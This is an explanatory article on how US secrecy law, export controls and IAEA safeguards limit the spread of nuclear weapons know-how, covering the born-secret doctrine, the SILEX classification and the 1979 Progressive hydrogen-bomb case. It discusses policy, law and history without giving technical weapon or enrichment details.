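# Export controls and secrecy laws for nuclear weapons know-how, and how well they prevent proliferation

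## What a weapons programme needs, and what controls on knowledge can reach

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the ability to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, Pakistan, India, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially declared its arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearly survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts their combined total at about 12,200 weapons at the start of 2026.

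Since the 1940s the United States and its allies have tried to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, partly by controlling know-how, which includes both written information and the practical skills needed to make a weapon or its materials. They have classified it, required licences for passing it abroad, and agreed common rules on what supplier countries may sell. How much these controls can achieve depends on what a country seeking nuclear weapons lacks.

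### Material, design and people

A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a workable design, and people and industry able to build the weapon. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also lists computing power, money and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) adds a missile or aircraft to carry the weapon, armed forces able to look after it, and a political strategy for having it.

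Fissile material has usually been the hardest part. Uranium occurs in nature, but not in a directly usable form, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. The isotope needed for weapons is mixed with a far more plentiful one, which differs only in its number of neutrons and so has a very slightly different mass. Separating the two takes specialised industrial plant. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors and has to be extracted in a different kind of plant. Levite and Dalton call fissile material a critical bottleneck and a comparatively visible one, so outsiders usually judge a country's distance from a bomb by its material and pay less attention to everything else.

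The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion through 1945, or some $30 billion in 2012 money. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), estimates that roughly 80% of that went on the plants that produced fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The project was a crash effort that ran several production methods side by side, so its costs are not a reliable guide to those of later programmes. But more than half a century later, the Carnegie Endowment (2001) still described getting the material as the major technical barrier.

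A design is easier to come by. The Carnegie Endowment judged that most contemporary states could draw a blueprint for an early-generation bomb, and noted that American college students had produced plausible ones from unclassified information. But it said that building a reliable weapon also takes a technical team with special facilities and financial backing. The physicists who worked on the first bomb underestimated the engineering involved. In The Independent, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi retold the physicist Edward Teller's story that a colleague, Eugene Wigner, had advised him not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems.

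### Know-how on paper and know-how in people

In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and send it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can. People get it by practice, or by working alongside someone who already has it.

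The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-century Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi wanted an argument against state planning of science and had no interest in arms control. Dennis's example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired someone who had worked on the original.

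However, manufacturers can build tacit knowledge into machines. Dennis also describes a standard method for copying DNA that at first worked only when a gifted technician in each laboratory carried it out. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that anyone can buy. Where this happens with equipment useful to a weapons programme, a control on selling the machine also controls know-how, and a leaked manual for the machine may be more useful than the original scientific paper.

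Dennis argues that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that this gap alone is unlikely to stop it. So a government that guards its documents perfectly and keeps its experts at home should expect to delay another country's programme, but probably not stop it.

Know-how also divides by subject, into how to design a weapon and how to produce the material for it. Popular histories dwell on design and physics, which Wellerstein attributes partly to secrecy. The Smyth Report, the US government's official account of 1945, was full of physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it, while the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the great plants remained unpublished. For a government that has no fissile material, production know-how is more valuable than design know-how. It is also harder to control, because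 much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons uses. The plants that make fuel for power stations rely on it, so a country cannot withhold all of it and still have a nuclear power industry that trades abroad. Warhead design has hardly any civilian use, so keeping it secret does little harm to the civilian economy.

Terrorist groups are unlikely to build and run an enrichment plant, so knowing how to produce nuclear material is almost useless to them. Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, concluded that a well-organised and sophisticated group could potentially carry out a nuclear attack if it first acquired a stolen bomb or enough nuclear material for one, though the attack might be one of the hardest missions a group could attempt. The main defence against such groups is therefore physical security for existing stocks. They could use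 design information, however, so secrecy about design may matter more against a small group without laboratories of its own than against a determined state, which can probably work around it.

### Secrecy law, export law and safeguards

Secrecy law governs who may have certain information. In the United States, the main category is Restricted Data, which covers information on weapon design and on the production and use of fissile material. People need a security clearance to see it. Secrecy law suits explicit knowledge held by people the government can vet and prosecute, but it cannot stop a physicist in another country from working out the same information independently.

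Export law governs who may receive something, and much of what it covers is not secret. A manufacturer may teach its own workforce to make a piece of dual-use equipment but still need a licence to pass that knowledge to a customer abroad. Customs officers can inspect goods at a border, but information can be sent abroad without passing through such a check. Export law therefore controls the release of "technology", its term for information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending a parcel of drawings abroad can count as an export, and so can an email, a download, a phone call or a training course, which lawyers call intangible transfers. Under US rules, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office may have made a "deemed export" to that colleague's country, even if the information never crosses a border. Information already available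 to the public is generally not controlled.

National governments issue export licences, and international bodies have no power to do so. The World Nuclear Association's *An Effective Export Control Regime for a Global Industry* makes this point on behalf of the nuclear industry, which finds the resulting differences between countries inconvenient. Supplier states coordinate voluntarily, chiefly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* describes the group's remit as covering technology as well as material and equipment.

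The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out safeguards inspections to check whether a state's declarations of its nuclear material are correct and complete. Levite and Dalton stress that these inspections are narrow in scope. Unless the UN Security Council grants special powers in a particular case, the agency has no routine mandate to investigate weapon design, missiles or military preparations, and no other international institution has one either. It also depends heavily on the inspected state for access. A government could even lawfully use the inspectors' reports to document how much material it has built up.

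Secrecy laws, export controls and inspections cannot in practice stop a scientist who works on warhead design in his own country without foreign help, unless his government wants to stop him. Foreign secrecy laws do not bind him, he imports nothing that needs a licence, and inspectors have no material to count.

### From voluntary silence to India's test

Scientists introduced the earliest controls on nuclear knowledge, before any law required them. German chemists showed in December 1938 that neutrons could split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, an émigré at Columbia University in New York, began pressing colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that this first attempt failed, mainly because Szilard's circle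 could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and partly because the Americans did not all agree that secrecy was necessary.

Individual scientists started withholding papers early in 1940. That June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers on fission before journals printed them. Sensitive papers went to a short list of researchers, with a promise that they would be published later under their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The government neither urged this nor took part.

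One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that their effort might have gone quite differently had they learned of the American result. Quist may be right, and this is about the best outcome that scientific self-censorship could achieve. But Wellerstein attributes the German failure to the lack of an industrial programme, and correct figures for graphite would not have provided one.

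Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in August 1946 with the first Atomic Energy Act. The Act moved control of all atomic energy work from the Army to a civilian commission, created the legal category of Restricted Data, and cut the British off from American information even though they had worked on the wartime project. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

At the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower changed direction and proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear energy under international supervision. Training was a large part of what followed. Carrigan's main example is South Africa, which sent students and staff to foreign nuclear facilities, some of them under Atoms for Peace. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran the country's Atomic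 Energy Board. Most of the training concerned peaceful technology, but South Africa still built a handful of nuclear weapons, which it dismantled in the early 1990s.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the exchange into a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get access to civilian technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. India did not join, and in 1974 it used knowledge from its civilian programme to set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Alarmed supplier states responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Levite and Dalton estimate that India did not begin manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

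The treaty is now under strain. Its May 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, and Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) noted that it was the third in a row to fail over a single regional issue. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and begun broader attacks in February 2026. By October, with the war continuing, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as facing a decision about whether to stay in the treaty.

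### Denying the means or reducing the wish

People who work on proliferation have long disagreed about how to prevent it. McGoldrick (2013), in *Nuclear Trade Controls*, describes two sides. One focuses on technological capability and argues that governments should deny access to know-how and equipment because the spread of nuclear technology makes the spread of weapons more likely. The other focuses on motives for seeking weapons, such as insecurity, domestic politics and prestige. It favours security assurances and international norms, and some of its supporters think the American policy of secrecy and denial after 1945 failed. McGoldrick thinks both views have merit.

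The best reason to look at motives is that many states capable of building nuclear weapons have not done so. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, calculated that only about one-fifth of capable states had built them. He argued that controls on technology cannot be the main reason the rest had not, since they acquired the capacity anyway, long before inspections had much credibility. Levite and Dalton list twenty-one governments that explored nuclear weapons and do not have them, among them Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil and South Korea. They suggest several explanations, none of which they say can be conclusively proven: American or Soviet protection, threats to withdraw it, a judgement that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and domestic aversion to nuclear weapons. Denying states technology and know-how may still have contributed, because a government deciding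 whether to seek a bomb considers, among other things, how hard other countries have made it to get one.

A country's motives can also change faster than its industrial capacity. Levite and Dalton report that Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", that many South Korean politicians want the capability to develop weapons, and that Finland's parliament removed a categorical legal ban on nuclear weapons in June 2026. They link American allies' renewed interest to fear that the United States will withdraw its protection. If American reassurance weakens, the remaining obstacle is the difficulty of making fissile material, and the case for denial gets stronger.

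Sagan (2010), a political scientist at Stanford, objects to treating supply and demand separately, because doing so has drawn attention away from how each affects the other. A large civilian programme may alter the politics of a weapons decision, for instance by creating laboratories and officials with an interest in going further. Slowing supply can also affect demand. Dennis favours obstructing the spread of tacit knowledge because the delay gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to influence a government's intentions. That delay may be too short. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Libya and Iran both came close to acquiring production-scale enrichment plants while under IAEA safeguards, though neither was then subject to the stronger inspection rules of the Additional Protocol.

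## How US law makes nuclear weapons information secret from the start

The main American law on nuclear secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the Act of 1946, whereas ordinary government secrecy is based on presidential orders. Quist describes the two Acts as the only American laws ever to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

Congress first considered a narrower bill, introduced by Senator Brien McMahon in December 1945, that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist recounts that the line between the two proved hard to draw. Members also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The final Act controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

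### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11(y) of the 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified or moved to another category. It applies whether or not disclosure would cause harm, and it covers a private citizen's data as well as a government laboratory's.

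Taken literally, this definition would cover much of what a power company knows about its own reactors. The government has narrowed it by declassifying information. The Department of Energy took over these powers in 1977, and its current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* lists six areas of information that officials presume to be Restricted Data and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified. The secret list includes detailed weapon designs, even for retired weapons, and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. The open list includes basic science, general descriptions of production processes, and civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except for uranium enrichment technology. Officials may depart from either list in a particular case.

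The department therefore leaves most of the theory open and guards engineering detail, much as the Smyth Report did in 1945.

### Secret before anyone has decided

Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to act. This is called the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. According to Quist, the reasoning is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it needs to be controlled before anyone has had time to assess it.

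In practice, officials do assess new information. Under the current rules, anything new that fits the definition is presumptively classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director considers whether release would help another country or a terrorist group to get a weapon, or would damage foreign relations, and weighs this against the information's value to public debate, economic growth and government programmes. The director also considers whether the information is already so widely known among informed observers that classifying it would make the whole system less credible. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

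Quist, a classification specialist, thought an earlier version of these rules fit poorly with the Act. If information is secret by operation of law, officials cannot "classify" it. They can only decide whether it meets the definition and, if so, whether to declassify it. Quist doubted that the Act let officials apply a "significant doubt" test. The objection is technical, but it shows that the department's system is more moderate than the one Congress enacted, and that much of this moderation depends on the department's own rules.

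Trained staff called derivative classifiers make most everyday classification decisions by comparing documents with written guides. Only the Department of Energy can rule on possible Restricted Data that no guide covers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* requires agencies to limit even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know. An inventor outside the government therefore cannot look up whether an idea is secret, and has to ask.

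### Who may see it and how it gets out

People normally need both a security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran the system, used two clearances, "Q" for all classified atomic energy information and "L" for only the lowest level of secrecy. From 1955 it also issued access permits to companies that wanted Restricted Data for civilian business. The Atomic Energy Act lets the military use its own clearance procedures. A member of the armed forces may see Restricted Data needed for a particular duty if the relevant defence agency certifies the need and finds that access will not endanger security.

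The Department of Energy must declassify Restricted Data that it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 Act was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect security. Congress relaxed the test in 1954 because American industry wanted to build power reactors and Atoms for Peace meant sharing more information abroad. The department now reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public can propose that it declassify something. But Restricted Data never becomes public automatically after a set time. A leak does not declassify it either, although the department will consider declassifying it if the leak is authoritative enough.

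The Departments of Energy and Defense can move some information to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. They must agree that the information relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that ordinary defence secrecy can protect it. Military personnel can then handle it with military clearances. The two departments must also agree before releasing it to the public, and the President decides if they disagree. A similar category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, covers other countries' nuclear programmes and makes it easier for American intelligence agencies to share what they know.

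For decades, information moved out of the Restricted Data category could not be moved back. The Department of Energy later concluded that it had moved too much. In 2010 Andrew Weston-Dawkes of its Office of Classification told an advisory board that Formerly Restricted Data included "some of the most sensitive design information". Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in August 2011 for the power to return such material to Restricted Data, as Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reported. Congress agreed in 2013. The Departments of Energy and Defense can now return weapon design information to the category if they jointly find that the reason for moving it has gone or diminished, that Restricted Data would be the more appropriate category, and that the change would serve national security. The intelligence director takes the Defense Department's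 place when the information concerns foreign programmes.

All of that information was still classified. Rules issued in the late 1990s let officials classify new information even in a previously declassified area, unless that information has already spread widely in open publications. Quist notes that earlier interpretations of the Act had treated declassification as irreversible.

### Offences and injunctions

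Restricted Data is a very broad category, but the crimes attached to it are narrower because they depend on what the accused intended or knew. The main offence under the U.S. Code is communicating Restricted Data, whether or not the person obtained it lawfully. Someone who passes it on intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who merely has "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years. Acquiring Restricted Data also carries up to life imprisonment, but only if the person intends to injure the country or help a foreign one.

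Current and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees commit a separate offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it, and knew or had reason to believe both that it was Restricted Data and that the recipient was not authorised. The offence requires no harmful purpose. The maximum penalty in the U.S. Code is a fine of only $12,500, with no imprisonment. Prosecutors can still use other laws, since the Act does not displace them.

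An outsider who publishes Restricted Data without intending harm or having reason to expect it would therefore seem to have committed none of the main communication offences, even though the information would still be Restricted Data. This gap matters most for people who have never held a clearance or promised to keep anything secret.

The government can also act before publication. When the department judges that someone has violated the Act or "is about to," the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. The government has taken only one unwilling private party to court over Restricted Data, the magazine The Progressive in 1979.

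### How ordinary classification differs

Most American secrets are "National Security Information", which officials classify under a presidential order. This category covers only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control ..." the government, as quoted in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood's newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists. Restricted Data can include information that meets none of these conditions.

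| | Restricted Data | National Security Information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Presidential order |
| Start of secrecy | When the information comes into existence | When an authorised official classifies it |
| Privately created information | Can be covered | Normally outside the system |
| Automatic declassification | None | Possible on a set date or event |
| Final appeal within the executive branch against a refusal to declassify | Department of Energy | An interagency panel |

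Enforcement also differs. *Violations*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on access to classified information in the civilian nuclear industry, provides for injunctions against breaches of the Atomic Energy Act. For National Security Information, it refers instead to the sanctions in the presidential order.

American law has one other major secrecy control over private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patents. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described both patent secrecy and Restricted Data as federal controls on privately generated science.

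### Secrets that private companies created

Secrecy News illustrated the reach of the Act with the example of a citizen who thinks of a nuclear weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin. In theory, the government could claim a right to seize the napkin. According to Quist, the Act does not forbid anyone to create Restricted Data, but a person without a clearance might not be allowed to keep what they had created.

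The clearest real case is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a process for enriching uranium. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought rights to evaluate and develop it. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the Energy Secretary had classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. SILEX was reputedly cheaper than existing enrichment methods, and officials argued that it could help someone make material for weapons as well as power stations. An official described the procedure as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision.

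SILEX was the first case under a 1998 rule that the department adopted after public interest groups criticised the idea of private Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify such information, and they must do so in writing. The department must also publish a notice, though the notice can omit all the details. The rule restrains the department because, in effect, it requires a deliberate official act before a private invention is treated as classified, even though the Act implies that such information is classified from the moment it is created.

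SILEX was not the first private case, though. Secrecy News once called it unique, but corrected itself after hearing from Weston-Dawkes, by then the department's classification director, who recalled at least one earlier case involving a technology that resembled a different laser enrichment method. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered that in the early 1970s the government had also considered some of the laser fusion work at KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. These are officials' offhand recollections, and there may be other, unpublicized cases.

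The government has more often relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four agreed. Under a 1972 public notice, "any person" working on isotope separation was to contact the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so it could advise them on classification.

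Everyone in these examples cooperated. A company that hopes to build an enrichment plant will eventually need the government's approval, so it has good reason to come forward and little reason to sue. These cases are much weaker evidence of how a private person with no commercial interest in the government's goodwill would act. No court has made a final ruling on whether the born-secret doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

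### Keeping secrets from an ally

Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on the bomb after the war, but the 1946 Act ended this cooperation. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

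Congress reopened the exchange in stages. A 1951 amendment allowed the United States to give other countries information on reactors and on producing fissile material, but only if the National Security Council recommended it and the President found that it would not endanger American security. The 1954 Act let the Defense Department share what allies needed for defence planning and for training their forces. Britain tested thermonuclear weapons in 1957. The next year Congress amended the Act again, and the American and British governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored cooperation on weapon design.

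The law now allows the United States to exchange Restricted Data about weapons with a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", if that country needs it to improve its own weapons. This keeps the United States from helping an ally build its first bomb. But an ally must make that progress without American help to qualify, which somewhat rewards the behaviour that the rest of the system is meant to discourage. Countries without weapons can receive some Restricted Data, for example on civilian reactors. The U.S. Code also permits sharing for purposes such as accounting for fissile material and verifying treaties.

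France had tested a bomb in 1960 but had no agreement with the United States like Britain's. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported in Foreign Policy that American officials had been secretly helping the French weapons programme since the early 1970s. Some of this help was "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they intended to do and the Americans indicated when they were on the wrong track. Ullman presented this as a way to help without openly breaching the law on Restricted Data. If the account is right, any rule about communicating secrets has a weakness, because a warning that an approach will fail can save an experienced team months of work without any document changing hands. The account also shows that secrecy can depend on policy towards a particular country, and that officials will relax it when they think an ally's bomb serves American interests.

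Withholding nuclear information did not stop Britain, a determined industrial country, from building a bomb, and people sometimes cite this as proof that nuclear secrecy does not work. But Britain was unusually hard to keep information from, because Penney and his colleagues had learned much of what they needed in the American programme before an Act of Congress restricted sharing. The same policy would have been a greater obstacle to a country starting without such people.

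The date of the test also doesn't show how long American secrecy delayed the British bomb. That would require knowing when Britain would have tested one with full American cooperation, and it might then have made different choices. The cut-off may even have made Britain want a bomb more, since ministers had just learned how quickly American help could disappear.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows authorised researchers as well as outsiders. During the war the Manhattan Project used compartmentalisation, giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Quist reports that this caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. Civilian science administrators had introduced the practice before the Army did, though the Army usually gets the blame. They did so partly to convince the military that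 academics could keep secrets. The secretary of their committee later said that such rigid separation had been unnecessary, although it had probably made the armed services more willing to trust the scientists.

The effect on private research is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the four centrifuge companies would have found if they hadn't given up their work. Other companies may have stayed out of the field because they expected the same treatment. The open list in the department's rules suggests that the burden on basic science is now fairly light, while anyone with a new idea for enriching uranium still faces uncertainty.

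Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the government has done. In 1996 the Department of Energy promised to publish a history of American production and stocks of highly enriched uranium. It said the study would help non-proliferation efforts and health and environmental regulators. Staff finished the study in 1997, and the department declassified it early in 2001. That June, Secrecy News found that the department was still withholding it, and a spokesman could not explain why. The Atomic Energy Act no longer prevented its release, which suggests that officials can keep information secret out of habit after the legal reason has gone.

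Historians face another delay because the U.S. Code, with some exceptions, calls for reviewers to search old government records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data before the records' automatic release. The search takes time even when reviewers find nothing. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, proposed treating Formerly Restricted Data more than 25 years old like other classified records. The Federation of American Scientists wanted to abolish the Formerly Restricted Data category.

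The government replies that its rules already protect the public. Officials may not classify information to hide a crime or an administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not withhold information that concerns only the environment or the health of workers or the public. People with access to secrets can challenge a classification without retribution. In a letter to Congress, Chu argued that some design information needed more protection than it was getting.

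These safeguards are worth having, but the Department of Energy largely oversees itself. It decides what is Restricted Data and also hears the final appeal within the executive branch. Its 2018 rule revision, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, also dropped some outside scrutiny. The revision removed the provision for an Openness Advisory Panel, which had lapsed when the Energy Secretary abolished its parent board in 2006, and ended an annual report on the department's classification decisions. The department said it had received only one request for the report since 1997, and that people could still ask for specific information under the Freedom of Information Act. That is a fair reason to end the report, but it leaves the public with fewer regular ways to see how the department uses its powers.

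The safeguards are also easier to remove than the secrecy, because they are in regulations rather than the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, as part of a deregulation drive ordered by President Trump. The classification rules would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim was still open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the rules lapsed, Restricted Data would remain secret under the Act, but the ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment and the "significant doubt" test would disappear.

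## When the information is already public

Restricted Data stays classified even after a leak, so Department of Energy rules bar people with access from confirming a classified fact they see in a magazine or commenting on its accuracy. Doing so would show readers which of the many published claims are right. Under export law, by contrast, exporters generally need no licence to send unclassified technology abroad once anyone can freely obtain it.

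The difference between secrecy law and export law matters most for compilation, the gathering of separately public facts into a whole that reveals more than the parts. Secrecy law can make the result a secret. Export law exempts published information, generally regardless of what the facts reveal together.

### A student's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using public information. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the project and gave it an A. Phillips wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better, and argued that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". Nobody built or tested the design, and Phillips had better training and supervision than most people would. But the paper showed how much information about bomb design someone could collect without a security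 clearance.

Accounts of the government's response differ. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made distributing it illegal. In popular retellings, the FBI confiscated it. The government did not prosecute Phillips, so no court examined its actions. He published a book about the affair in 1978. The claim that officials classified the paper is best treated as unconfirmed, and under the born-secret doctrine they might not have needed to classify it.

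### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Three years later the government did go to court, against The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons production. Day and Morland hoped that demystifying the weapons would encourage public criticism and advance disarmament.

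Morland was a former Air Force pilot with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He had no clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. Over six months he pieced together a description of how a hydrogen bomb works from public material, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees. The Department of Energy had approved the visits, and Morland usually told people who he was and what he was doing. Someone may still have given him classified information, by accident or on purpose, so it isn't certain that everything he used was public.

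A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb. None had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors dismissed the suggestion, he sent the draft to the department. On 27 February 1979, Day also sent officials a copy and asked them to check its accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the draft. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

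The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, saying he would have to "think long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. Much of the press sided with the government or feared that the magazine would lose and set a damaging precedent. The Washington Post told the magazine to "forget about publishing it". Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

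Part of the case was heard in closed hearings. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances, but Morland and the editors declined them because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so their own lawyers could not tell them what had happened there.

### What the government argued

The government admitted that some of Morland's information was public. But according to Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It said a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with that of the earlier disclosures. It also argued that public information could be censored if someone combined it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

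The government also claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. This case is easier to make because it does not depend on compilation. Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb had once been cut at the insistence of officials, supported the claim in a sworn statement that he had not found Morland's design concepts in the public literature.

Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to prove a leak or an earlier decision to classify for either claim, because it relied on the born-secret doctrine.

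Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory testified for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was an unexpected witness for the magazine who could dispute the government's technical claims from direct experience. He had been trying for years to get some of the same physics declassified because it was important to civilian fusion research.

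### Why Warren stopped publication

Warren accepted that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. Even where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill Morland needed to assemble them, which included recognising what was relevant, asking the right questions and making good guesses. Warren compared him to G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

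The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding "blind alleys", though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. He said a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and imaginative scientists. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their calculations, and for about a year no one noticed.

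This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, since the "negative guidance" that Ullman described would save work in the same way. The judge's other evidence was weaker. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to get. But there may have been so few because few countries had the industry or the wish to build one.

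American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means stopping publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that a government at war could stop newspapers from publishing troop movements. Forty years later, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Warren thought the Pentagon Papers case was different from Morland's because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific law covered them. The Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article, and Warren thought publishing it was comparable to revealing troop movements.

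Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but later courts or governments could repair the damage. A mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference a "disparity of risk".

The comparison is lopsided because Warren weighed a definite loss of press freedom against the worst imaginable result of publication without estimating how likely that result was. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. If any chance of annihilation is enough to justify censorship, a judge could use Warren's reasoning to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons.

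He also had to find that the magazine had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that he more or less assumed this once he had decided the information could do harm. On this reading, the requirement gives outsiders little protection, since any publisher whom officials have warned would seem to meet it.

Warren had serious doubts about restraining the article. As far as he knew, no court had restrained a publication in this way before. He quoted the adage that "bad cases make bad law" and observed that wise and patriotic people disagreed completely about the article. He refused to appoint a panel of expert witnesses because he expected it only to add more opinions, and he held no hearing where lawyers could cross-examine either side's experts.

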